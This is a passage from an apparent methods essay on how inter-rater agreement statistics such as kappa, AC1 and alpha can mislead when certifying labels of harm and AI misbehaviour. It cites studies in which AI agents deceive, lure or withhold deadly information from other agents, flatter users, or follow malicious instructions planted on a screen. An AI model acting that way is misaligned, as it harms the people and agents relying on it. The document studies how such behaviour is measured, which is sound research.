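Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to AC1's baseline, 2p(1 − p), because it is the chance that two independent raters *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and it can be high when the raters' marks are unrelated. In one of their examples, both raters mark 90% of items and agree on 80%, the minimum possible at that rate. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. The figures are the same if both raters mark 10% of items and never mark the same item.

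Simulations by Menzner and Leidner gave a similar result. When raters marked items at random, each with a 20% chance of a "yes", AC1 averaged 0.53 and pooled kappa was about zero. They don't regard this as an error in AC1, since a score of zero means something different under each baseline. But the difference is large for rare harms. If the two raters with 98% agreement had marked items at random at the same flag rates, the expected AC1 would still have been about 0.98.

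AC1 also depends on the length of the checklist. Menzner and Leidner worked through an example in which three people labelled four sentences using a list of 31 kinds of bias, of which they used only 11. For those 11 labels, percent agreement was 75.8%, AC1 was 0.65 and pooled kappa was 0.23. With the full list, percent agreement rose to 91.4% and AC1 to 0.90, while kappa stayed at 0.23. Four sentences are too few to judge the raters, but the arithmetic applies to any long list. A safety project could raise its average agreement by adding harms to its checklist that never occur in its data. If raters checked for those harms, their agreement that none was present may be informative, but it doesn't show how well they agreed on the harms they did find.

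Kappa can also be zero when two raters agree on almost every item. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, two people checked samples of automated work and judged nearly all of it correct. Kappa was 0.000 for some samples because one of the two gave the same answer every time. Suppose one rater approves everything and the other approves 95%. They agree on 95% of items, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero. The sample can't show whether the first rater would recognise a bad item, or even whether they read the items carefully. Interrater correlation can't be calculated for a rater whose answers never vary.

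No single agreement statistic is enough for a rare label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside alpha and kappa because lopsided labels are common in safety evaluation. Also reporting how many items both raters marked and how many only one marked would show readers how much of the agreement came from items both marked and how much from items neither marked.

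### Same ranking, different thresholds

A moderate score can have very different causes. Suppose two raters would rank 1,000 responses in the same order, from most to least harmful. The first flags the worst 50 and the second flags the worst 200. They disagree on the 150 in between, so percent agreement is 85%. Kappa is 0.35, and the correlation between their flags is 0.46. These are the highest values possible when one rater flags 5% of responses and the other flags 20%.

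Delgado and Tibau's algebra explains why the two figures differ. Let *c* be the share of items that both raters mark, minus the share expected by chance, which here is 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.04. Then calculate

c / [a(1 − b)] and c / [b(1 − a)]

where *a* and *b* are again the flag rates. The results are 1 and 0.21. Correlation is the geometric mean of these two numbers (the square root of their product), and kappa is their harmonic mean, which is lower unless they are equal. When raters have the same flag rate, kappa and correlation are identical for yes/no marks. When flag rates differ, correlation lowers the score less.

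If the raters had given severity scores instead of yes/no marks, their rank correlation would have been 1 and would not have reflected their different thresholds. As James notes, two people's scores can be perfectly correlated even when one person consistently scores higher than the other.

Now take another pair, who each mark 125 of the 1,000 responses but have only 54 in common. Their kappa is also 0.35.

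| | Same ranking | Different choices |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rates | 5% and 20% | 12.5% and 12.5% |
| At least one rater marks | 20.0% | 19.6% |
| Both raters mark | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Kappa | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Correlation | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The first pair of raters need to agree on how serious a problem must be before it counts. The second pair disagree about which responses are harmful, and moving a threshold won't resolve that. Kappa and the two prevalence figures are nearly the same for both pairs, but each rater's flag rate makes the pairs easy to tell apart.

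### Perfect agreement and the wrong answer

Suppose two teams label the same responses, including the one about coming off an antidepressant, under different guidelines. The first team counts a dosing schedule as harmful only if the response fails to recommend a professional. The second counts any dosing schedule given to someone without medical supervision as harmful. Every rater applies their team's guidelines perfectly. The first team finds harm in 5% of responses and the second in 20%.

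Within each team, percent agreement is 100%, and kappa, alpha, AC1 and interrater correlation are all 1. Prevalence is the same under the any-rater and majority rules, so changing the threshold would not reveal a problem either. But one team's prevalence is four times the other's. At most one can be right for any given definition of harm, and we cannot tell which from either team's agreement score. Only comparing the teams' labels would reveal the difference.

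Emotion labels are a rare case where rater agreement can be checked against another source, because the person who wrote a post can say what they were expressing. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Six other people and five language models then labelled each post, using the GoEmotions categories. The models generally agreed with one another more than the human raters did, as measured by the GoEmotions correlation measure.

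Li and colleagues took a majority vote among the people and another among the models. Both still matched the authors' own labels poorly, with kappas between 0 and 0.45 depending on the emotion. The models came somewhat closer to the authors than the people did, so greater agreement did go with greater accuracy here. But the models' agreement with one another greatly overstated how well they had identified what the authors meant.

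Authors can misjudge or misreport their own feelings, but their reports are a reasonable reference when the task is to identify the emotion the writer expressed. If the task were to identify the emotion a typical reader would perceive, agreement among readers would be much better evidence.

### The usual cut-offs

Researchers often turn kappa into a word, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

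| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | poor |
| up to 0.20 | slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions of the kappa scale were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes Krippendorff as giving 0.800 as the customary minimum for alpha and 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value for tentative conclusions. A kappa of 0.65 would therefore be "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, while an alpha of 0.65, calculated in nearly the same way, would be below both of Krippendorff's thresholds.

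The choice of statistic can also change how agreement is described. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same diagnoses of a personality disorder. On the Landis and Koch scale, the first is "moderate" and the second "substantial". Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should apply the scale to AC1, because the scale was meant for kappa and AC1 is usually higher. In the example with 98% agreement and two shared positives, agreement on this scale would be "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

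A fixed cut-off also ignores what the labels are for. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* advises that what counts as good agreement depends on the use. A kappa of 0.5 might be enough to pick out responses for further review, where a second reader will catch many of the mistakes, but it would be a weak basis for banning a user on one rater's vote. Kappa also varies with prevalence, so raters can pass a cut-off on deliberately provocative conversations that they would fail on ordinary ones.

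### From one rater to the mean of five

The statistics so far describe how well individual raters agree. The published labels in most data sets combine several raters' answers, which usually makes them more stable than a single rater's. Wong and Paritosh use the term *k-rater reliability* for the agreement between two sets of combined labels, each from a separate group of *k* raters.

For averages, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the answer. If the intraclass correlation for single ratings is *r*, the reliability of the mean of *k* ratings is

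kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of 1.5 / 2.2, or 0.68. With three raters it would be 0.56, and reaching 0.8 would take ten. Reliability rises with more raters because differences that aren't shared across the pool average out.

Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on 353 pairs of words that people had scored for similarity from 1 to 10. In the original data, the reliability was 0.590 for one rater and 0.950 for the mean of 13. They then paid two new groups to repeat the task. Agreement between the groups was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for means of 13. Using only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted the whole curve of reliability against number of raters. Wong and Paritosh suggest publishing both figures, because the single-rater figure describes the labelling process and the *k*-rater figure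 describes the data that people use.

The formula applies to the mean, which for yes/no votes is the vote share, but not to a label that depends on whether that share passes a threshold. Vote shares of 0.4 in one group and 0.6 in another are fairly close, but they give opposite labels under the majority rule and the same label under the any-rater rule.

The two collections from the section on thresholds both have a flag rate of 10% and an intraclass correlation of 0.3. In one, the chance of a flag varies smoothly between items. In the other, 27% of items each have a 37% chance of a flag and the rest have no chance of one. Suppose two separate groups of five raters label each collection.

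| What the two groups compare | Smooth spread | Two kinds of item |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's vote | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mean of five votes | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1-of-5 label | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 3-of-5 label | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The first two rows give correlations, and the last two can be read as either correlation or kappa. The any-rater label is slightly more reliable than the majority label in one collection and far more reliable in the other. In the second collection, at least one of the five raters nearly always marks an item that anyone might flag, but whether three of them do is largely luck. A project that quoted 0.68 as the reliability of its majority labels would overstate it more than threefold.

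The two collections have the same flag rate and intraclass correlation, so no formula based only on those figures could give the right answer for both. Wong and Paritosh's direct method works for thresholded labels. A project can have two groups of five raters label the same sample, apply its counting rule to each group's votes, and calculate kappa between the two resulting sets of labels. If it already has ten votes per item, it can split them at random into two groups of five instead of collecting new ratings.

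## Whether agreement can certify labels of harm or misbehaviour

Developers often publish a kappa or alpha as evidence that their labels can serve as *reference labels*, the answers treated as correct when scoring a safety filter or an automated judge. The agreement is a reason to trust the labels, much as we believe two witnesses who describe the same car without having spoken to each other. Suppose two raters work separately and each marks 10% of responses as deceptive. By chance alone, they would both mark only about 1% of responses. If they both mark the same 8%, something about those responses has probably led both raters to the same answer.

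Agreement is the strongest evidence of accuracy when raters' errors are independent. Two raters agree on a yes/no item when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability *a*, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree on 95% of items and do better than guessing, each must be right about 97% of the time. Without independence, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5%, because they could both be right, or both be wrong, on every item they agree on.

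Low agreement rules out a label as an accurate measure of harm or misbehaviour. If raters are interchangeable draws from a pool, the correlation between one rater's marks and any fixed property of the items can't exceed the square root of the agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa or the intraclass correlation. The maximum correlation is 0.37 for a kappa of 0.14 and 0.92 for a kappa of 0.84. High agreement raises the maximum, but the actual correlation may still be far below it.

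### Recent labels of AI behaviour

Some projects have reached high agreement on labels that sound hard to apply. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) used labelled examples to test a method for detecting deception. The examples came from 600 scenarios that pressure a model to mislead someone, such as one in which a financial adviser has reasons to misrepresent a risk. In each, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a "thought" giving its view of the situation and then a response. Two specialists in AI deception independently labelled both parts.

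Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, studied agents that operate a computer for a user. Three raters judged whether each of 2,264 steps was aligned with the user's request or misaligned in one of three ways: it followed malicious instructions planted on the screen, caused harm by mistake or had nothing to do with the task.

Other projects found less agreement. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot with 48 invented conversations. Their three raters called a response sycophantic only if the user had expressed a belief or preference, the response moved towards it, and this made the response less sound, for example by leaving out a needed correction.

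In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents choose between four rooms, and only one agent knows which room is deadly. Three raters sorted that agent's behaviour in 24 games into categories such as "disclosed", "lured" and "withheld".

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, asked how far an agent's reasoning recognised a risk, what type of action the agent took, and whether the action was safe. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether one agent could persuade, deceive or coerce another, for instance into approving a proposal it should reject. They used language models to score the transcripts and measured how well two people agreed with the scorer and with each other.

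| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Deception in the thought | kappa 0.87 |
| Cai and colleagues | Deception in the response | kappa 0.84 |
| Ning and colleagues | Misaligned steps | Fleiss' kappa 0.84 |
| Shang and colleagues | Safety of the action | alpha 0.76 |
| Shang and colleagues | Type of action | alpha 0.73 |
| Shang and colleagues | Recognition of the risk | alpha 0.51 |
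| Casey and colleagues | Category of behaviour | alpha 0.71 |
| Li, Barry and colleagues | Sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate | alpha 0.67 |
| Smith and colleagues | Flags | kappa 0.27 |
| Smith and colleagues | Findings | kappa 0.14 |

Measured prevalence depends little on the counting rule for the deception labels, which is a practical strength. In the final labels, 39.5% of the thoughts were marked deceptive. If each expert marked about that share, a kappa of 0.87 means they disagreed on roughly 37 of the 600. Prevalence would then be about 43% if one vote were enough and 36% if both were required, a much smaller gap than in most of the data sets described earlier.

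It is less clear what the experts agreed about. The prompt asked DeepSeek-R1 to write each thought, and Cai and colleagues call these thoughts elicited self-reports. They also consider it an open problem to tell, without access to a model's internals, whether the model knowingly chose to deceive. Two experts can therefore agree that a thought expresses an intention to mislead without knowing whether it reflects what produced the response. Casey and colleagues collected similar private thoughts in their game and excluded them from the classification.

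The computer-use collection contains many clear cases, and about 44% of its steps are misaligned. Ning and colleagues kept runs with attacks only if the attack had succeeded. They also had a language model choose from 13 templates for mistakes, such as deleting a file, and spliced the resulting actions into normal runs.

Kappa falls as positives become rarer, so the same raters could have a much lower kappa in ordinary use. On a yes/no version of the task, raters who each label 96% of aligned steps and 96% of misaligned steps correctly, with independent errors, would have a kappa of 0.84 if 44% of steps were misaligned, which matches the published figure. If only 1% were misaligned, their kappa would be 0.18.

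In the sycophancy pilot, alpha varied widely between questions in the same rubric. The first question, whether the user had expressed a view at all, sounds the simplest but had the lowest alpha, 0.46. The second and third had alphas of 0.64 and 0.72. Part of the gap between the first and third arises because most of the conversations contained a user's view by design, which made raters' answers to the first question lopsided. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 64% for that question, compared with 55% for the third. If chance agreement had been 55% for both, the first question's alpha would have been 0.57. The rest of the gap reflects real disagreement, since pairs of raters agreed on 80.6% of answers to the first question and 87.5% of answers to the third.

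Disagreement on one criterion often made no difference to the final label. A response is labelled sycophantic only if it meets every criterion, so two raters can disagree about whether the user expressed a view and still agree that the response isn't sycophantic. That helps explain why the final label's alpha, 0.67, is well above the alpha for the first criterion.

Casey and colleagues could say where most of their raters' departures from the automated classification came from, because the classification follows fixed rules. Two rules accounted for most of them:

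- **Who first proposed sending another agent to the deadly room.** If the informed agent did, it "lured". If it only went along with someone else's plan, it "withheld".
- **Whether a deceptive act still counts if the agent later gives a warning.** Under the rules it does, and the game is "mixed".

If the informed agent never gave a warning, the answer to the first question changes only the type of deception. This may be one reason why alpha was higher, at 0.76, when the raters chose only between honest, mixed and deceptive. Both problems call for clearer instructions and examples, which more raters or a different threshold wouldn't provide.

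### What a low score rules out

Kappas of 0.27 and 0.14 do not prove that the labels are worthless. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, each of the two people agreed more with the automated scorer than with the other person. This can happen when two people make many independent mistakes in judging something that the scorer measures more consistently. If errors are independent, the correlation between two raters is the product of their correlations with whatever they are both tracking, so two people who each correlate at 0.52 with it will correlate at only 0.27 with each other.

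The pattern doesn't show that the scorer was right, since it may have consistently measured the wrong thing. But the property may still be measurable, and two people may be too few to measure it. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if agreement between single raters is 0.27, averaging 11 raters would give a reliability of 0.8. If agreement is 0.14, it would take 25 raters.

A low kappa can also reflect a small, lopsided sample. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026), two people checked whether an automated evaluator had handled individual steps correctly. On one kind of step they agreed in 15 of 18 cases (83.3%), but kappa was only 0.341. In the simplest pattern that fits these figures, changing one answer could have raised kappa to 0.61, so the score is a poor basis for either accepting or discarding a label.

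The ceiling on accuracy also assumes interchangeable raters. If an expert and a novice label the same items, low agreement between them is weak evidence about the expert's accuracy. In *Four Bridges*, one rater matched the automated classification in 96% of games and the others in 83% and 75%. The three may have differed in how carefully they applied the rules, but such differences can't be seen from a single alpha for the group.

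### Errors that raters share

When raters make the same mistake, it registers as agreement in the statistics. That may have happened with the chatbot conversations that Aroyo and colleagues collected, where a majority of crowd raters often passed conversations that experts called unsafe.

The usual reply is that raters with different backgrounds are unlikely to share a blind spot. That's a good reason to recruit varied raters, but several of these projects chose raters for expertise or availability. Cai and colleagues used two specialists from the same research field. Two of the three raters in the sycophancy pilot had co-written the paper that proposed the definition. Such raters may apply a definition more consistently than outsiders would, so their agreement is weaker evidence that others would read it the same way.

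Discussion can also turn independent errors into shared ones. Cai and colleagues settled their remaining disagreements through discussion. The kappas measure agreement before that discussion, but the detector's scores depend on the labels that came out of it. Discussion probably corrected some slips, but the more confident expert may also have prevailed on some hard cases. Only a third person who hadn't taken part could test which happened more often.

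### Easy items and pooled scores

An overall score depends on the mix of easy and hard items. For *AURA-Eval*, Shang and colleagues compared the majority verdict of five language models with a human reference label for 84 actions. The two matched on 78.6% of actions overall, 97.4% where the models were unanimous and 63.0% where they were split. A sample with a higher share of unanimous cases would have produced a higher overall figure with the same models and people.

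An overall agreement score correctly describes how often raters would agree on a response from the collection it covers, even if 90% of the responses are easy. But it doesn't transfer to a collection with a different mix of easy and hard responses, and when most responses are easy, it mostly describes items for which the counting rule makes no difference.

Pooling different questions can also raise an agreement score. Across the three questions in *AURA-Eval*, overall alpha was 0.742, above Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667. The average of the three separate alphas, weighted by the number of items, is 0.666, just below that threshold.

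The difference comes from the estimate of chance disagreement, which was about 0.74, 0.80 and 0.46 for the three questions separately. The pooled alpha implies an estimate of 0.89, which is the value obtained by combining the labels from all three questions. Combining them counts a risk-recognition label for one item and a safety label for another as a possible mismatch, even though the task never offered both as answers to the same question. Including these impossible mismatches raises the estimate of chance disagreement, which gives a higher alpha for the same observed agreement.

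Shang and colleagues publish all the separate figures, so readers can make this calculation. They base their main claims on the two questions with higher agreement and use the risk-recognition labels only for diagnosis. From the pooled 0.742 alone, readers could not have seen the weaker agreement on risk recognition.

### Items left out

Removing items that human raters disagree on raises agreement between people and automated checkers almost by definition. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), two people reviewed an automated audit of 45 items. The audit's answers matched one person's on 82.2% of items and the other's on 71.1%. On the 32 items where the two people agreed, the audit matched their shared answer 87.5% of the time.

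The counts behind these percentages show that the improvement came from dropping the 13 disputed items. The audit matched the first person on 37 items and the second on 32, including 28 that all three labelled alike. On the disputed items, it must therefore have matched the first person nine times and the second four times, an average of exactly half. With yes/no labels, this average is always half, because an automated checker matches exactly one of the two people on each disputed item. Dropping such items raises the average match whenever the checker does better than 50% on the rest.

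Shang and colleagues dropped eight of the 251 items they had sampled because four scenarios had no clear user request, three actions fitted more than one type, and one passage of reasoning fitted more than one level of risk recognition. The last four are borderline in the strict sense, since more than one label was defensible.

Seven of the eight dropped items came from the question about action type, where alpha was 0.73 on the 77 items that remained. With those seven included, alpha would have been about 0.68 if the raters had split two to one on each, or about 0.65 if all three had chosen different types. The exclusions could therefore be the reason alpha passed the 0.667 threshold.

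Excluding an item can still be the right decision. If nobody can tell what the user wanted, the action has no correct label, and keeping the item would add noise to a benchmark. Shang and colleagues removed the four unclear scenarios from the benchmark itself, along with others that had the same problem. But the resulting agreement figure applies only to clear situations, and real users sometimes make unclear requests.

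The effect is harder to judge in the study of computer-use agents. Before the three raters began, one experienced person removed "uninformative" steps, such as clicks on empty parts of the screen and steps in which the agent only waited. Raters might have agreed that a pause was harmless or disagreed about whether it served the task. Ning and colleagues report agreement only for the steps that remained, where it was 0.84.

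### Which standard the raters share

High agreement shows that raters apply similar standards, but not that those standards are right. *Four Bridges* counts an agent as deceptive if it neither shares what it knows nor uses that knowledge to help the others. This definition is deliberately broad enough to include silence, and the paper cites a tradition in philosophy that includes deception by omission.

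The definition of deception greatly affects some results. The model Grok 4.6 counted as deceptive in all 49 games in which it knew about the deadly room. In 69% of them it "withheld", meaning that it kept silent or went along with a plan that endangered another agent. If deception required something more active, Grok's rate would fall from 100% to 31%. The raters could agree perfectly under either definition.

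The deception rate also depends on how mixed games are counted. Claude Sonnet 5 was deceptive in 29 of its 49 games, honest in eight and mixed in 12. Casey and colleagues count mixed games as neither honest nor deceptive, so the model's published deception rate is 59%. Counting any game with a deceptive act would raise it to 84%. GPT-5.6 Terra had only one mixed game, so its rate would rise from 6% to 8%.

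One reply is that researchers choose how to define a label, and agreement is only meant to show that raters applied that definition. This is reasonable if the paper states the definition and publishes the separate categories, as Casey and colleagues do. But the agreement score then supports only the claim that raters applied the definition consistently, which is narrower than the claim that the agent deceives in 73% of games.

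### Which agreement a figure describes

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), a study of sycophancy in eight versions of Google's Gemini model, describes how agreement figures can mislead. A Gemini model scored 8,830 responses on five-point scales for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal. The study also used a pass/fail verdict based on the refusal scores. Five people then rated 73 of the responses.

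The verdict agreed with the human panel at a kappa of 0.78, which would normally count as strong support, but the rank correlation between the model's and the panel's sycophancy scores was only 0.23. Keough warns readers to treat the 0.78 as evidence about the verdict alone. The two figures can differ so much because the verdict mainly records whether a response declined the request, and a response can decline while flattering the user. Of the 1,760 responses with moderate sycophancy scores, 94% passed.

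The 0.78 is also for agreement between the automated judge and the people as a group. Keough notes that the people agreed with one another much less. They weren't an independent panel either, because one was Keough and three were members of his family. He therefore treats the comparison as a consistency check, not as ground truth.

The paper also reported how often the judge agreed with itself. Its first version gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88 for responses from older Gemini models and 0.49 for those from Gemini 3.0, and presented the drop as evidence that newer models flatter in subtler ways that are harder to judge. Keough later found that the 0.49 came from a different judge's votes on a subset of 200 responses, and he withdrew both figures. Kappa recalculated from the original judge's votes was 0.81 for the older models and 0.84 for Gemini 3.0, so there was no drop.

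Even the corrected figures are weak evidence of accuracy. Three votes from one model come from the same training and instructions, so any systematic error tends to appear in all three. A reader who saw only "kappa = 0.8" in a summary of the study couldn't tell whether it measured a judge's agreement with itself or with people, or whether the labels were for refusal or flattery.

### Cases with a known answer

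To certify that labels are accurate, researchers need to compare them with something besides the same raters' other votes. One option is to plant items whose correct label the researchers already know. *SameFact* (2026) contains 300 pairs of situations that differ in a single safety-relevant fact, so the same action is safe in one and unsafe in the other.

A project could place both versions among its ordinary items without telling the raters which they are. The share of unsafe versions labelled positive estimates the sensitivity of the whole procedure, including its counting rule. The share of safe versions not labelled positive estimates its specificity. If a panel labels 90 of 100 unsafe versions positive, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 83% to 94%.

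The supposedly known answers need checking too. Two people audited 120 of the *SameFact* pairs on five points, including whether the safe version was safe and the unsafe version unsafe. Both approved the safe version in 118 pairs and the unsafe version in 107. Whenever they disagreed on these two points, one of them had answered "unclear". Both approved 105 pairs on all five points. A project that planted all 120 pairs as test items would sometimes penalise raters for hesitating over a doubtful case.

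Constructed cases may also be clearer than natural ones, which would make raters look more accurate than they are. These cases are most useful for exposing failure. If a panel with an alpha of 0.9 misses half of the planted harms, its labels can't be trusted despite the high agreement.

The sycophancy pilot had the materials for such a test. Its designers wrote 14 of the conversations to be clearly sycophantic, 28 to fail on a particular criterion or condition, and six to be ambiguous. They report how well the raters agreed with one another, but not how well they agreed with these intended labels. That comparison would have shown whether the raters agreed for the right reasons, at least as the designers understood sycophancy.

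### Expert review of agreed items

Projects usually send disputed items to an expert. To find errors that the raters share, the expert must also review a random sample of items on which the raters agreed, without seeing their labels. For labels of harm, the most important items to check are those that every rater judged harmless.

Checking for harms that all raters missed takes a large sample when those harms are rare. Suppose an expert reviews 300 responses that all raters passed and finds none harmful. The 95% upper limit on the share of passed responses that are harmful is still about 1%. If the published prevalence is 1%, the true figure could be nearly twice as high. Reviewing 3,000 passed responses and finding none harmful would lower the limit to about 0.1%.

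As described earlier, *Guarding with Judgment* reduces the work by adjudicating agreed labels only when a model disagrees with them. This selected only 3.9% of the labels on which two people had agreed. The method can find more errors per hour of expert time than reviewing a random sample. But it can't be used to estimate how many errors remain, because it never examines items that the model and both people get wrong in the same way.

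### Agreement on borderline items

Reporting agreement separately for borderline items answers the objection that easy items dominate the overall figure, if the project chooses those items sensibly. *Guarding with Judgment* uses four labels: allow, warn, review and refuse. Its raters reached a kappa of 0.817 on the two middle labels, which suggests they could apply the hard part of the scale consistently.

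That figure covers only the 5,748 items for which both raters chose "warn" or "review". They agreed on 5,230 of these and disagreed on 518. Across the whole collection they disagreed 4,032 times, so the figure leaves out 87% of their disagreements. It excludes, for example, items that one rater would allow and the other would mark with a warning, although these are clearly borderline.

If none of the excluded disagreements were between "allow" and "refuse", the raters agreed on only 56% of the items that at least one of them placed in the middle. The true share depends on how many disagreements were between those two labels, but the selection of items can strongly affect the score.

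A fairer approach is to identify borderline items before the raters vote. Tang and colleagues did this for their phone-operating agents, although 40 cases gave only a rough estimate. For *AURA-Eval*, Shang and colleagues sampled actions on which a panel of language models had disagreed, so the selection did not depend on the human votes. Models and people may find different items difficult, so neither method will catch every borderline item.

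### A second pool of raters

The k-rater reliability described in the previous section compares two groups from the same pool. *Cross-replication reliability* compares groups from different pools, such as paid online workers and clinicians, or raters in two countries. It takes one rater from each pool and calculates

1 − (disagreement on the same item / disagreement expected on items paired at random)

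Kappa can be computed between raters drawn from different pools. A low result could mean that the pools apply different standards, or only that raters within each pool disagree with one another. Dividing the result by the square root of the product of the two within-pool kappas separates these explanations. A value near 1 means that the pools agree about as well as their internal consistency allows.

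The two teams in the previous section labelled harm in 5% and 20% of the same responses, each with perfect internal agreement. If the second team marked everything the first did, a rater from one team and a rater from the other would disagree on 15% of responses, compared with 23% for responses paired at random. Their chance-corrected agreement would be 1 − 0.15 / 0.23, or 0.35. The second row of the table shows two inconsistent pools that share a standard.

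| | Agreement within each pool | Agreement across pools | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent pools, different standards | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Inconsistent pools, same standard | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The comparison shows that the first pair of pools needs an agreed definition of harm, even though it looks perfect when judged by internal agreement alone. The second pair looks unusable by that measure, but it needs more raters per item, because its two pools differ only through noise that averaging can reduce.

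Low agreement between pools doesn't show which pool is right, and pools that agree can both be missing the same problem. A second pool is most informative if it differs from the first in a way that matters for the label. For the response about coming off an antidepressant, a second group of online workers would show whether the first result could be repeated, while a group of psychiatrists could show whether both groups of workers had missed a danger.

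## How the threshold passes into automated judges and published rates

Most published rates of model misbehaviour come from automated labels rather than directly from human votes. A developer with millions of conversations pays people to label a few hundred or a few thousand of them, and uses those labels to check a classifier or a *model judge*, a language model that labels outputs in place of people. The classifier or judge then labels the rest, and the published rate is the share it flags.

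The counting rule still affects that rate. Two of five raters marked the response about coming off an antidepressant as harmful, so under the majority rule its reference label is harmless. If the judge flags it, the developer records a false positive, whereas under the any-rater rule the flag would count as correct. The developer may then raise the judge's cut-off or reword its instructions until such flags stop. After that, the judge will pass similar dosing schedules in conversations that no rater reads.

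### Personal attacks on Wikipedia

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017), in *Ex Machina*, estimated how common personal attacks were among 63 million comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They had about ten raters judge each of 115,737 comments, and counted a comment as an attack if a majority of its raters did. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, 0.9% counted as attacks.

They then trained a classifier that scores each comment from 0 to 1, and chose a cut-off of 0.425, where its false positives and false negatives were roughly equal in number. In a million comments like those in the random sample, raters would label about 9,000 as attacks by majority vote. The classifier would miss about 3,300 of these and wrongly flag about 3,400 others, so its total would nearly match the raters' total. For 2.2 million comments from 2015, the classifier gave an attack rate of 0.8%.

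The majority rule largely determined that result. If Wulczyn and colleagues had required seven votes out of ten, the same procedure would have given a higher cut-off and a lower rate from the same scores. An any-rater rule would have raised the rate, probably by a lot. Raters disagreed on most of the labelled comments, so more than half evidently had at least one vote for "attack", while only 11.7% had a majority. Both figures cover the whole labelled collection, two thirds of which came from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks.

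The classifier learned from vote shares, so its score predicts the share of raters who would call a comment an attack. The cut-off of 0.425 reproduces the majority count even though it is below one half, probably because predicted vote shares are less extreme than real ones.

Other findings in the study depend on the counting rule. After allowing for false positives, Wulczyn and colleagues estimated that 17.9% of attacks led to a warning or a block within a week. A looser rule would have counted milder comments as attacks, and moderators would presumably have acted on a smaller share of the total.

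### Choosing a judge and its cut-off

A model judge that scores responses on a scale also needs a cut-off. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) asked several models to rate the 350 DICES conversations from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe). They counted ratings of 3 or more as unsafe, except for GPT-3.5, where they used a cut-off of 2 because it had worked better on a separate set of human-labelled conversations.

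GPT-4 and the majority of raters disagreed about 48 conversations, but their prevalence figures differ by only 1.7 percentage points because most of the disagreements cancel out. The majority labelled 27 conversations unsafe that GPT-4 labelled safe, and GPT-4 labelled 21 unsafe that the majority labelled safe, a net difference of six.

The two groups of errors were of different kinds. In 17 of the 27 cases, the user had asked for advice and the chatbot had given an innocuous answer. In 15 of the 21, the chatbot had made a biased statement that raters didn't find harmful, or had stayed neutral towards a hateful remark. If a developer stopped the chatbot giving personal advice, the raters' rate could fall noticeably while GPT-4's barely moved, so a judge that matches the human rate today may not match it after the model changes.

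The way a project combines votes can also affect which judge it chooses, because a judge that does well against majority labels could do badly against any-rater labels or vote shares. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) lists the measures that earlier studies used to compare judges with people, and each measure goes with particular ways of combining the human ratings. A common one, the hit rate, compares a single label derived from the people's ratings with a single label derived from the judge's.

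### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If developers know how often a judge errs, they can correct its rate. The standard method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. It reverses the formula for measured prevalence given earlier:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 3% of responses, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The corrected rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. In a set of 8,800 responses, 100 would be harmful. The judge would flag 90 of those and 174 harmless responses, for a total of 264.

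The "true rate" here is the prevalence that human raters would have found under the counting rule used for the reference labels. Suppose the 100 harmful responses each have at least three votes out of five, another 340 have one or two votes, and 130 of the judge's 174 false positives are among those 340. Under the any-rater rule, these 130 become correct flags, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity change.

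| Reference labels | Harmful responses | Flagged by the judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.1% |
| 1-of-5 | 440 | 220 | 0.50 | 0.9947 | 5.0% |

The judge, its flags and the measured rate of 3% are the same in both rows. Each corrected rate is right for its own rule, but the correction can't show which rule to prefer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to model judges. They acknowledge this limit by stating their assumption that raters don't disagree, or that a predefined procedure has already settled their disagreements.

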